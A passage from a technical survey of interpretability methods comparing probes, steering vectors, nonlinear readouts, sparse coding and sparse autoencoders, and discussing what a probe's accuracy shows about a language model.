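| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

In five of the six rows, a direction that reads well steers much less strongly than the difference of means on matched texts. The exception is truthfulness in Gemma, where removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the effect of the difference of means by about two thirds. Even there, the best steering direction was closer than the best reading direction to the difference of means.

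The difference of means wasn't always the best steering direction either. In the main runs, some intermediate direction moved sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen.

Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference of means affects the output. At λ = τ, the cosine with the difference of means is 0.25 to 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The predicted effect is the product of these two numbers, which is well below 1. Over all 14 directions, these predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. The predictions were too low for Gemma, where the difference of means has a large component that helps neither reading nor steering. That component resembles the shared vector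 a\* in Proposition 9.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, which requires a different rule for each kind of vector. They fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's, using neutral texts, and another map N from B's activations back to A's. A vector v that is added to A's activations becomes Mv in B. A probe w that reads A's activations can be applied to B's after N maps them back to A, so its weights in B are Nᵀw.

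The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probes. The transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison is rough because AUROC is a ranking score while the steering effect is a change in output, and because an AUROC near its maximum leaves little room for differences. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand.

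### A case where averaged probes steer well

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a developer's instructions conflict with a user's, such as when one asks for JSON (a data format) and the other for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10 per cent of these cases. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which side it would follow.

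The difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 at its best layer, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the difference of means corrected for covariance. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt scored 0.80, so the plain difference of means barely improved on it. The directions had low cosine similarity. Ignoring sign, the cosine averaged 0.02 between the plain and corrected differences of means, and 0.30 between the corrected one and logistic regression. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

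They steered the model on four of the conflicts and measured how often it followed the developer, excluding broken responses such as endless repetition. Without steering, it did so 13.2 per cent of the time. Adding the corrected difference of means, which separated the two outcomes best at the layer they steered, raised the rate to only 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53 per cent.

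The failure of the best-separating direction fits the account above, but the success of the averaged probes complicates it, because each of those probes is a vector for reading. At a lower steering strength, the average reached 39.5 per cent, while the four probes used singly reached only 11 to 26 per cent. Perhaps each probe contains weights that cancel the noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging dilutes these weights while keeping what the probes share. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't steer with the plain difference of means, which would have been the most informative comparison. Some of the measured gain may also be spurious, because their automatic check for the present tense tested for an absence of past-tense verbs, so a response that had switched to the future tense counted as a success.

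### A case where no direction steers

Choosing the right kind of vector doesn't guarantee an effect. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search step by step, including dead ends, and finds a correct answer 71 per cent of the time. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the search.

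Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe vectors, with differences of means, and with vectors that they had optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. They tried many positions, strengths and parts of the model, choosing the settings on separate data. None of the vectors gave a consistent improvement. In tests on 256 puzzles, the most favourable results shown for the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were these:

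- The difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four.
- The directly optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three.

Steering with probe vectors at all 22 available heads corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. Steering more often during the search changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

With so few puzzles, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, since five corrections against four failures is compatible with a true gain of two or three percentage points. A large benefit is much less likely. Confusing probe vectors with representation vectors can't explain its absence, because the difference of means and the optimised vector did no better than the probe. A more plausible explanation is that whether a search is going well depends on the puzzle's numbers and the moves made so far, and adding the same vector to every puzzle doesn't supply the move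 each one needs.

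## Linear and nonlinear readouts compared in experiments

In theory, a layer can hold many features that nonlinear readouts can recover but linear probes can't. To find out whether trained networks contain such features, researchers fit both kinds of readout to the same activations and compare their scores on held-out inputs. If the nonlinear readout does much better, the layer probably contains the feature in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

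### Small networks trained on labels

The most common nonlinear readout is a neural network with one hidden layer:

g(h) = ⟨w, ReLU(Wh + c)⟩ + c₀

Each row of W is a linear probe. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and w combines the rest. Researchers fit all the weights to labelled inputs, as they would for a linear probe. Such a network can compute |h₁ − h₂| as ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁). This absolute difference recovered the XOR feature in the earlier example.

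Nonlinear probes often do no better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark found that small neural networks hardly improved on linear probes for places and dates. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared the squared errors of probes for the values of numbers and found no clear advantage for a network with 256 hidden neurons. The Othello experiment mentioned earlier seemed to be an exception.

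### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone. Small networks could read the state of each square from the transformer's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like good evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

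In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the current player. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly at five points in the network, from the earliest (0) to a late one (6).

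| Readout and labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Small network, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each move scores 61.8 per cent. With the new labels, the linear probe beat the small network at every point.

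The reason is the same as in the XOR example. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the product sp is 1. If a layer represents s and p linearly, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of them gives their product. The old linear probes levelled off at 75 per cent. About half the squares are filled on average over a game, so a probe would score roughly that by classifying every empty square correctly and assigning colours to the discs at random.

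Nanda and colleagues also used their probe vectors to push the model's activations towards "mine" or "yours" at one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged and 0.12 for an earlier method based on the nonlinear probe.

The results from the small networks correctly showed that the activations determine the board. The mistake was to infer from the failure of one set of linear probes that the representation was nonlinear. A gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear readouts can therefore be a reason to try other labels, though it doesn't indicate which ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar board features.

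### Numbers on circles

To identify an integer n from 0 to 999, a linear probe for its value must be accurate to within 1/2, a two-thousandth of the range. A periodic probe needs less precision. For each of several periods T, it estimates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) with two weighted sums, then picks the integer that best fits the estimates.

With T = 10, the ten possible last digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the probe picks the right digit whenever its estimate is within 0.31 of the correct point. Once the last digit is known, the remaining candidates are 10 apart, so on a circle with T = 100 they are also 36 degrees apart. The same is true of the hundreds digit with T = 1,000. In this idealised case, six fairly inaccurate weighted sums can identify the integer exactly.

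Experiments support this approach. The sine-wave probe in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* recovered nearly every integer in most models. The probes scored zero on random and shuffled vectors, so they had not simply memorised the answers. The probe did badly only on OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors showed little of the periodic pattern.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended the comparison to numbers in ordinary sentences, at every layer of six models. Periodic probes were again the most accurate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) read digits from activations during three-digit arithmetic, and linear probes did poorly where other probes were highly accurate.

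How well a circular probe can read a number's last digit depends on how the model was trained. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested such a probe on the number vectors of two small transformers. The probe was right 84 per cent of the time for the one trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11 per cent for the one trained on three-digit addition. Chance is 10 per cent.

The information that periodic probes read is also available to linear ones. The six sums are linear probes, and only the final choice of an integer is nonlinear. A linear probe can also easily detect a yes/no feature such as "the last digit is 3", because a straight line can separate any one of ten points on a circle from the other nine. As with Othello, a different choice of feature makes a linear readout work.

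### Sparse coding

Probes and small networks both need labels for the feature. Sparse coding instead needs the layer's representation vectors, the columns of A, which researchers in this field call a dictionary. For each activation vector h, it finds the list z that minimises

½‖h − Az‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second favours lists with few active features. This is a version of ℓ1-minimisation that tolerates some noise. A standard way to solve it is iterative soft thresholding:

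1. Start with every z_i at zero.
2. Compute the residual r = h − Az, the part of the activations that the current list doesn't explain.
3. Add ηAᵀr to z, where η is a small step size. This raises the features whose vectors point along the residual.
4. Move every entry of z towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until z stops changing.

In the earlier layer with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), if only feature 3 is active, with value 1, then h = (0.6, 0.8). With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, step 3 first gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), and step 4 reduces this to (0.25, 0.35, 0.45). All three features appear active at this point, as they would with a fixed set of linear probes. But after about fifty rounds, the first two values have fallen to zero and the list settles at (0, 0, 0.9). The third value is 0.9 instead of 1 because of the penalty λ.

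A faster version called FISTA adds momentum, so that each step continues partly in the direction of the last one. If the dictionary is unknown, researchers can learn it from unlabelled activations by alternating between estimating the feature values with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reconstruct the activations better.

### Why one encoder layer isn't enough

A sparse autoencoder replaces the repeated steps with a single pass:

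ẑ = ReLU(Wh + c)

Training fits W and c together with the dictionary. Some autoencoders replace ReLU with Top-K, which keeps only the k largest readings, or with JumpReLU, which sets every reading below a learned threshold to zero.

A single output of a ReLU encoder is a linear probe followed by a nondecreasing function, so it can't separate inputs that the probe's weighted sum doesn't. The ReLU can set small amounts of interference to zero, but it can't adjust the reading based on which features are active.

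In the earlier example with three vectors at 120 degrees, a probe trained on data where features 1 and 3 never occur together could learn to compute z₁ − z₃. Adding a ReLU makes its output exactly right on every training input, but still wrong when features 1 and 3 are both active. Sparse coding restricted to non-negative values recovers all three combinations, apart from a small shrinkage due to λ, because it solves for the feature values separately for each input.

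Vompa concludes that standard sparse autoencoders operate in the linear regime, and suggests this is one reason they fail on new combinations. The conclusion is correct for a single encoder output. But researchers usually train a classifier on many outputs, and a weighted sum of several ReLU outputs is a small neural network, which can compute functions that no linear probe can.

### A test with unfamiliar combinations

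Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these readouts on artificial data, where they knew the true feature values and dictionary. They drew the entries of the dictionary A at random, set k features in the vector z to random values between 0 and 1, and computed h = Az. The task was to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

In the training data, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list. When feature 1 was inactive, any of the others could occur. In the test data, feature 1 was always active and occurred only with features from the second half, so the model had seen each feature in training but not these combinations.

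For the earlier case of three features and two neurons, Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a linear classifier's accuracy on the new combination, in which features 1 and 3 occur together. Suppose the vectors are 120 degrees apart, the first has length 2, and the others have length 1. A classifier that is perfect on the training combinations then computes z₁ − z₃/2 on the new one. It is right on only 75 per cent of these inputs, and all its errors are misses.

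The larger experiments measured the accuracy of a logistic classifier trained on each readout's estimates. They also measured the average correlation between the estimates and the true feature values, after pairing each feature with its best match. The linear probe had an advantage over the other learned readouts because it was a ridge regression trained on the true values of every feature.

| Readout | Accuracy on new combinations, 100 features | Accuracy on new combinations, up to 500 features | Correlation on familiar combinations, 10,000 features |
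|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true dictionary | about 0.97 | about 0.97 | at least 0.95 |
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | 0.88 | 0.92 | about 0.3 |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The first column comes from an experiment with 47 neurons, ten active features and at least 1,000 training inputs. The second comes from another experiment that varied the number of features. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe in the first experiment and did not consistently outperform it in the second.

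More training data helped sparse coding but not the autoencoders. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 inputs raised the correlation for sparse coding with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse as the data increased.

A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem either. In the three-feature case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 neurons to the encoder. It then recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly but mapped every input with the new combination onto a familiar one. A nonlinear readout can therefore have enough capacity and still fail if its training data didn't require it to distinguish the cases.

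These simulations also give an estimate of the unknown constant in the compressed-sensing bound. With the true dictionary, recovery became nearly perfect at about 2k log(m/k) neurons. For a million features and k = 100, that would be about 1,840 neurons, less than half of a 4,096-neuron layer. But the simulations had at most 200 features and ten active at once, and the formula assumes random vectors and a known dictionary.

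### Is the dictionary the bottleneck?

An autoencoder can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder uses a good dictionary badly. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. In most cases this hardly helped, and the correlations stayed at about 0.15 to 0.4, whereas sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Varying λ over three orders of magnitude didn't close the gap.

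The learned vectors had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity to the true vectors was about 0.2 to 0.35. The encoders also activated the wrong features. On inputs with ten active features, the ReLU autoencoder activated about 120, of which only about one was correct. The Top-K autoencoder activated the right number, but only 3 per cent were correct.

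The encoder was the main problem in the Top-K autoencoder with 100 features, although Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck. The autoencoder's dictionary was good, with an average cosine of 0.93, but only about half of the features its encoder picked were correct. Using FISTA with the same dictionary gave a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. The evidence on larger Top-K dictionaries is inconsistent, because one passage reports that the advantage disappears while a figure caption gives cosines above 0.9 at every size.

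The failure at large sizes may also be partly due to a shortage of data. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training inputs with ten active features each. With 10,000 features, each one appeared in only about five inputs, which is very little data for learning either a representation vector or a linear probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested larger training sets only with 100 features, so their results don't show whether more data would make dictionary learning work with many more features.

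### Adding iterations to an autoencoder

Vompa tried to improve the encoder instead. His iterative autoencoder starts with the output of a Top-K encoder and then refines it:

z ← TopK(ReLU(z + ηAᵀ(h − Az)))

This resembles steps 2 to 4 of soft thresholding, but it keeps the k largest values and doesn't shrink them. Training fits both the step sizes and the dictionary. Matching pursuit instead picks the feature that best explains the residual, subtracts its contribution, and repeats without revising earlier choices.

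Vompa trained these autoencoders, with 32 active features, on one layer of the image model CLIP and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. He then replaced the original activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss rose.

| Autoencoder | CLIP: R² | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: R² | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, single pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
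| Iterative, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Iterative, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Four rounds of refinement roughly halved the damage on the image model. On the language model, four rounds made no clear difference and sixteen increased the damage, while matching pursuit reduced it by more than half.

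Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can remove first. The method's weakness is that it never corrects its early estimates. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5 and their features have values 1 and 0.8. Matching pursuit estimates the first value as 1.4 and the second as 0.6. If the first value is 10 instead, the estimate is 10.4, so the relative error in that value falls from 40% to 4%.

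The Qwen results also show the limits of R², since the rise in loss varied threefold even though all the autoencoders reconstructed nearly 99.9 per cent of the variance. None of these figures measures how accurately any particular feature was recovered, because the true features of CLIP and Qwen are unknown.

### Classification tasks on real text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether sparse autoencoders help with ordinary probing. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. They ran most experiments on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

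The autoencoder method trained a logistic classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes. Five baseline methods used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

The researchers chose the best method for each task using validation data, then measured its AUROC on test data, to avoid favouring any method after seeing the results. Adding the autoencoder method to the options slightly lowered the average test score, although it was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. It gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Wrong labels would also make the validation data unreliable, so for that condition they compared the autoencoder method directly with logistic regression,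 and again found no advantage.

They also tested eight tasks on text unlike the training data. Some of the new texts were in another language, and others had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on raw activations often did better here too, partly because the other classifiers used irrelevant features. A classifier for the phrase "living room", for example, used a feature for living rooms but also one for objects connected with scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024.

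### Explaining the disagreement

Linear probes do well on real tasks, which is surprising if superposition hides features from them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that autoencoders are a poor substitute for proper sparse coding. They tested this on eight text-classification datasets by training a logistic classifier on each readout's output.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
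|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six, which supports the claim that a better method can remove the autoencoder's disadvantage. But its advantage over the linear probe was only 0.17 percentage points on each model, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand. The Pythia comparison also used only 50,000 tokens to train the dictionaries, a small sample for learning 2,048 features.

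A second possible explanation is that the real tests lacked the new combinations of features that defeat linear probes. This is true of the eight datasets, where training and test texts came from the same sources. Kantamneni and colleagues did use unfamiliar text, but they changed its language or wording and didn't separate features that had always occurred together. Their result is compatible with both accounts, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect autoencoders to fail on unfamiliar data too. Testing sparse coding on the same unfamiliar texts would be more informative, but neither team did this.

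Interference may also be weaker in real models than in the simulations. For random vectors and features at full strength, it is typically about √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d the number of neurons. That is 0.46 for ten active features in 47 neurons, but only 0.16 for a hundred in the 4,096 neurons of a Llama-3.1-8B layer. If real layers are like this, a linear probe loses little accuracy to interference on most inputs. The comparison is rough, since nobody has measured k and real vectors aren't random.

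Classifying one feature is much easier than recovering all of them. In the simulation with 10,000 features, the linear probe's average correlation with the true values was 0.07, yet it had an AUROC of about 0.93 for feature 1 on new combinations. A probe can therefore score well on specific tasks while recovering most other features poorly.

A direct test would compare a linear probe with sparse coding on the same activations, using real texts in which two features never occur together in the training set but do in the test set. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of features in this way.

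## What a successful probe shows about the model

Researchers often move from a probe's accuracy to a claim about the model, such as "the model knows whether this statement is true". The inference has several steps:

1. The probe predicts the feature on held-out inputs.
2. So the feature is linearly accessible on inputs of that kind.
3. So the model did the work of computing the feature, and the probe only read the result.
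4. So the probe reads this feature, and not another that varies with it.
5. So the model uses the feature when it produces its output.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if later inputs resemble the held-out ones and the claim is only about average accuracy. Each of the remaining steps needs evidence beyond the probe's accuracy.

### How much a probe can learn by itself

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 exactly how many labellings are possible. Take N activation vectors in a layer with d neurons, placed so that no flat surface passes through more than d of them. There are 2^N ways to label them 0 or 1. A linear probe with a constant can separate

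2 × [ C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d) ]

of these labellings, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With two neurons and three points, the formula gives all 8 labellings. With four points it gives 14 of the 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, the two missing ones are XOR and its opposite.

A linear probe on a layer of d neurons can produce every labelling of N points as long as N is at most d + 1. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, it can therefore split 4,097 points in any way. With 8,194 points, it can still produce exactly half of the labellings. The share falls sharply around that number. With 7,800 points, the probe can produce all but about four labellings in a million, and with 8,600 it can produce only about six in a million.

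Testing a probe on held-out inputs usually shows whether it has only memorised its training labels, because a probe that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new inputs. This check fails when the new inputs share something with the training inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this case in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. It can still succeed on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

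Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. All the probes in the table read ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, all tag scores built from ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
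| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags, but it has a far greater capacity to memorise, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe learned 71 per cent of the random tags.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property. Another of Hewitt and Liang's results suggests more caution. They fed ELMo's context-free word vectors into an untrained recurrent network and probed its output. The linear probe was right 96.3 per cent of the time, with a selectivity of 20.6, although the network had learned nothing about context. On ELMo's trained second layer, accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, at 96.6 per cent, but selectivity rose to 31.4. As Hewitt and Liang argue, this rise suggests that probes on the second layer depend less on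 recognising individual words.

Other researchers have questioned the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the tags by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the selectivity criterion wrongly assumes a random task can't draw on anything in the representation. That criticism seems right, because the activations carry the identity of the word, and a random tag is a function of the word. A high control score therefore shows both that words are easy to identify and that the probe can memorise.

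### Information and the readouts that can use it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a feature and learning it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the feature:

I(h; z) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature's value before seeing the activations, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. As with Alain and Bengio's image networks, the data-processing inequality implies that the activations can't hold more information about a feature than the input does. If no two texts give identical activations, the activations hold as much information about the feature as the text does, because the text could in principle be worked out from them.

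The activations and the text contain exactly the same information about every feature, whatever the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from this that asking how much grammar a layer contains is pointless, because the answer is known in advance. They also conclude that anyone who still wants to estimate the information should use the most accurate probe available, however complicated, because a weaker one gives a worse estimate. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

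Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that this view leaves out how easily a probe can extract the information. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from the activations of BERT (a language model from Google) and from fastText vectors, which ignore context. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the languages, fastText did as well as BERT or better. In Turkish, fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.36. By their own argument, BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector, so they must contain at least as much information as that vector, and the probes failed to extract some of it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of information.

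Xu and colleagues had proposed a way to do so in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their starting point is an encrypted message. It may contain complete information about an opponent's plans, yet it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted readouts:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

H_V(z | h) is the lowest average log loss that any readout in V can achieve when predicting z from the activations h, and H_V(z) is the lowest without them. If V contains every function, the difference H_V(z) − H_V(z | h) is ordinary mutual information. Other choices of V lead to familiar measures such as R².

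The layer h = (z₁, z₁ XOR z₂) from earlier shows how total and usable information can differ. Suppose the two features are independent and each is active on half of the inputs. The activations determine feature 2 completely, so they hold 1 bit of information about it. A logistic probe can do no better than predicting a probability of 1/2 for every input, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer computes |h₁ − h₂|, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the total information hasn't changed. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing can increase usable information without violating the data-processing inequality, because it makes existing information easier to use without adding any. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message has the same effect.

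Step 3, the claim that the model computed the feature, should mean that the model's layers made the feature easier for linear probes to read. A probe's score on the model can't show this by itself, so researchers also train the same kind of probe on the raw input, on context-free word vectors and on an untrained copy of the network. The improvement over the raw input measures what the layers contributed, and the improvement over the untrained copy measures what training contributed.

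*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure of ease, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe needs complicated weights or many examples, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

### Correlated features

Even if the model did make something easy to read, it may not be the feature named in the labels. If a set of statements about cities contains many true ones about China, a probe for truth can score well by detecting the word "China". More subtly, the probe may detect what most people believe, which agrees with the truth on most statements.

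Control tasks help interpret a probe's success if they preserve the structure that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat them in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position can't explain that difference, though another correlate of success might.

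The most direct way to check whether a probe detects a feature or a suspected correlate is to test it on inputs where one is present without the other. This works only for correlates that someone has thought of.

### XORs that no one expected

Probes can also read quantities that researchers would be unlikely to think of checking. One set of experiments gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, 3,000 statements about the locations of cities. Half were negated, as in "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Unsurprisingly, linear probes at layer 14 could read from the final full stop whether the text named Alice and whether it contained "not". They could also read the XOR of these two features, meaning whether exactly one of them was present, with close to 100 per cent accuracy on held-out statements. It is hard to imagine what use the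 model could have for this quantity.

If the layer held only the two separate features, a linear probe for the XOR would be wrong on at least one of the four combinations, so its accuracy here could not exceed 75 per cent. Higher accuracy requires the model to have combined the features nonlinearly. An informal attempt to repeat the result on a different model reached 75 per cent at most, so it gave no evidence of an XOR.

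Simple algebra makes the finding less mysterious. For two yes/no features,

z₁ XOR z₂ = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂

The product z₁z₂ is the AND of the two features, and their XOR is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, so a probe that can read both features and their AND can also read their XOR. More generally, any function of the two features has the form c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₁z₂. If both features and one such function with nonzero c₃ are linearly accessible in the layer, then the XOR is too.

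Such a term can arise in many ways. Some ANDs are useful for a model to compute, such as first name Michael and last name Jordan. Others may arise by accident. If the same attention heads carry information about two features, the presence of one may slightly change how strongly they write the other. The term may be small in either case. If c₃ is 0.05, the probe has to multiply the term by 40 to obtain the XOR, which also multiplies any noise by 40. The activations are consistent with a small term. "Not" and Alice showed up along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards.

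Another explanation is that random nonlinear functions produce XORs by chance. The experimenters rejected this after shuffling LLaMA's weights and repeating the test, though XORs did emerge from random networks in a separate simulation. A further explanation, still speculative, is that models compute many combinations of features early on in case a later step needs them.

Results from the shuffled model also revealed a flaw in the method. Some probes scored well below 50 per cent on held-out statements, which shouldn't happen with independent data. A likely cause is that the full dataset was balanced, so if the training set happened to contain more true than false statements about India, the held-out set contained more false ones. A probe that learned to associate "India" with truth would then get most of the held-out statements about India wrong.

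A layer can't make all XORs of its features readable, however they arise. N features have 2^N XORs, counting those of three or more features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that reading them all with linear probes takes about 2^(N/2) neurons if the features can occur in every combination. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 neurons in each layer, which is enough for at most 24 features. So only some XORs can be readable in the model, perhaps those of pairs.

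XORs also give probes a new way to fail on unfamiliar data. Suppose no training statement contains "not". Then "true" and "true XOR negated" have the same value on every training input, and a probe learns a mixture of the two. Let s be the distance the activations move when truth changes, and t the distance they move when the XOR changes, in an orthogonal direction. For the difference-of-means probe, the average gap in score between true and false statements is s² + t² in training. On negated statements, the XOR part reverses and the gap becomes s² − t². If the two signals were equally strong, the probe would be useless on negated statements. If the XOR is half as strong, the gap shrinks from 1.25s² to 0.75s², and the probe still ranks most statements correctly. In LLaMA, a probe for truth transferred well from statements by Alice to statements by Bob, but less well from plain statements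 to negated ones.

"Names Alice XOR contains 'not'" is a feature by Garg and colleagues' definition because it assigns a number to every text, and it is linearly accessible in LLaMA. Calling it a feature of the model suggests that the model also computes it for some purpose or gives it a vector of its own. Linear accessibility doesn't establish either. The same caution applies to features with natural names, like truth or sentiment. They are more plausible as features of the model because a language model would benefit from them, but that reason doesn't come from the probe's results.

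### Forming and using a representation

Lee and colleagues divide claims about linear representation into two kinds. A claim about formation concerns how the model computes its activations from the input. Their definition of a linearly represented feature, given earlier, is of this kind. A claim about use concerns how the model computes its output from the activations. To test a claim about use, a researcher intervenes on the activations to change the feature's value, then checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature really had the new value. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state which kind of claim they are making.

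Whether a probe can read a feature and whether the model uses it are logically independent. If every neuron in later layers gave one neuron a weight of zero, a probe could still read that neuron perfectly, but it would have no effect on the model's output. The separation is less clean in real models, but training does nothing to remove information that is useless but harmless.

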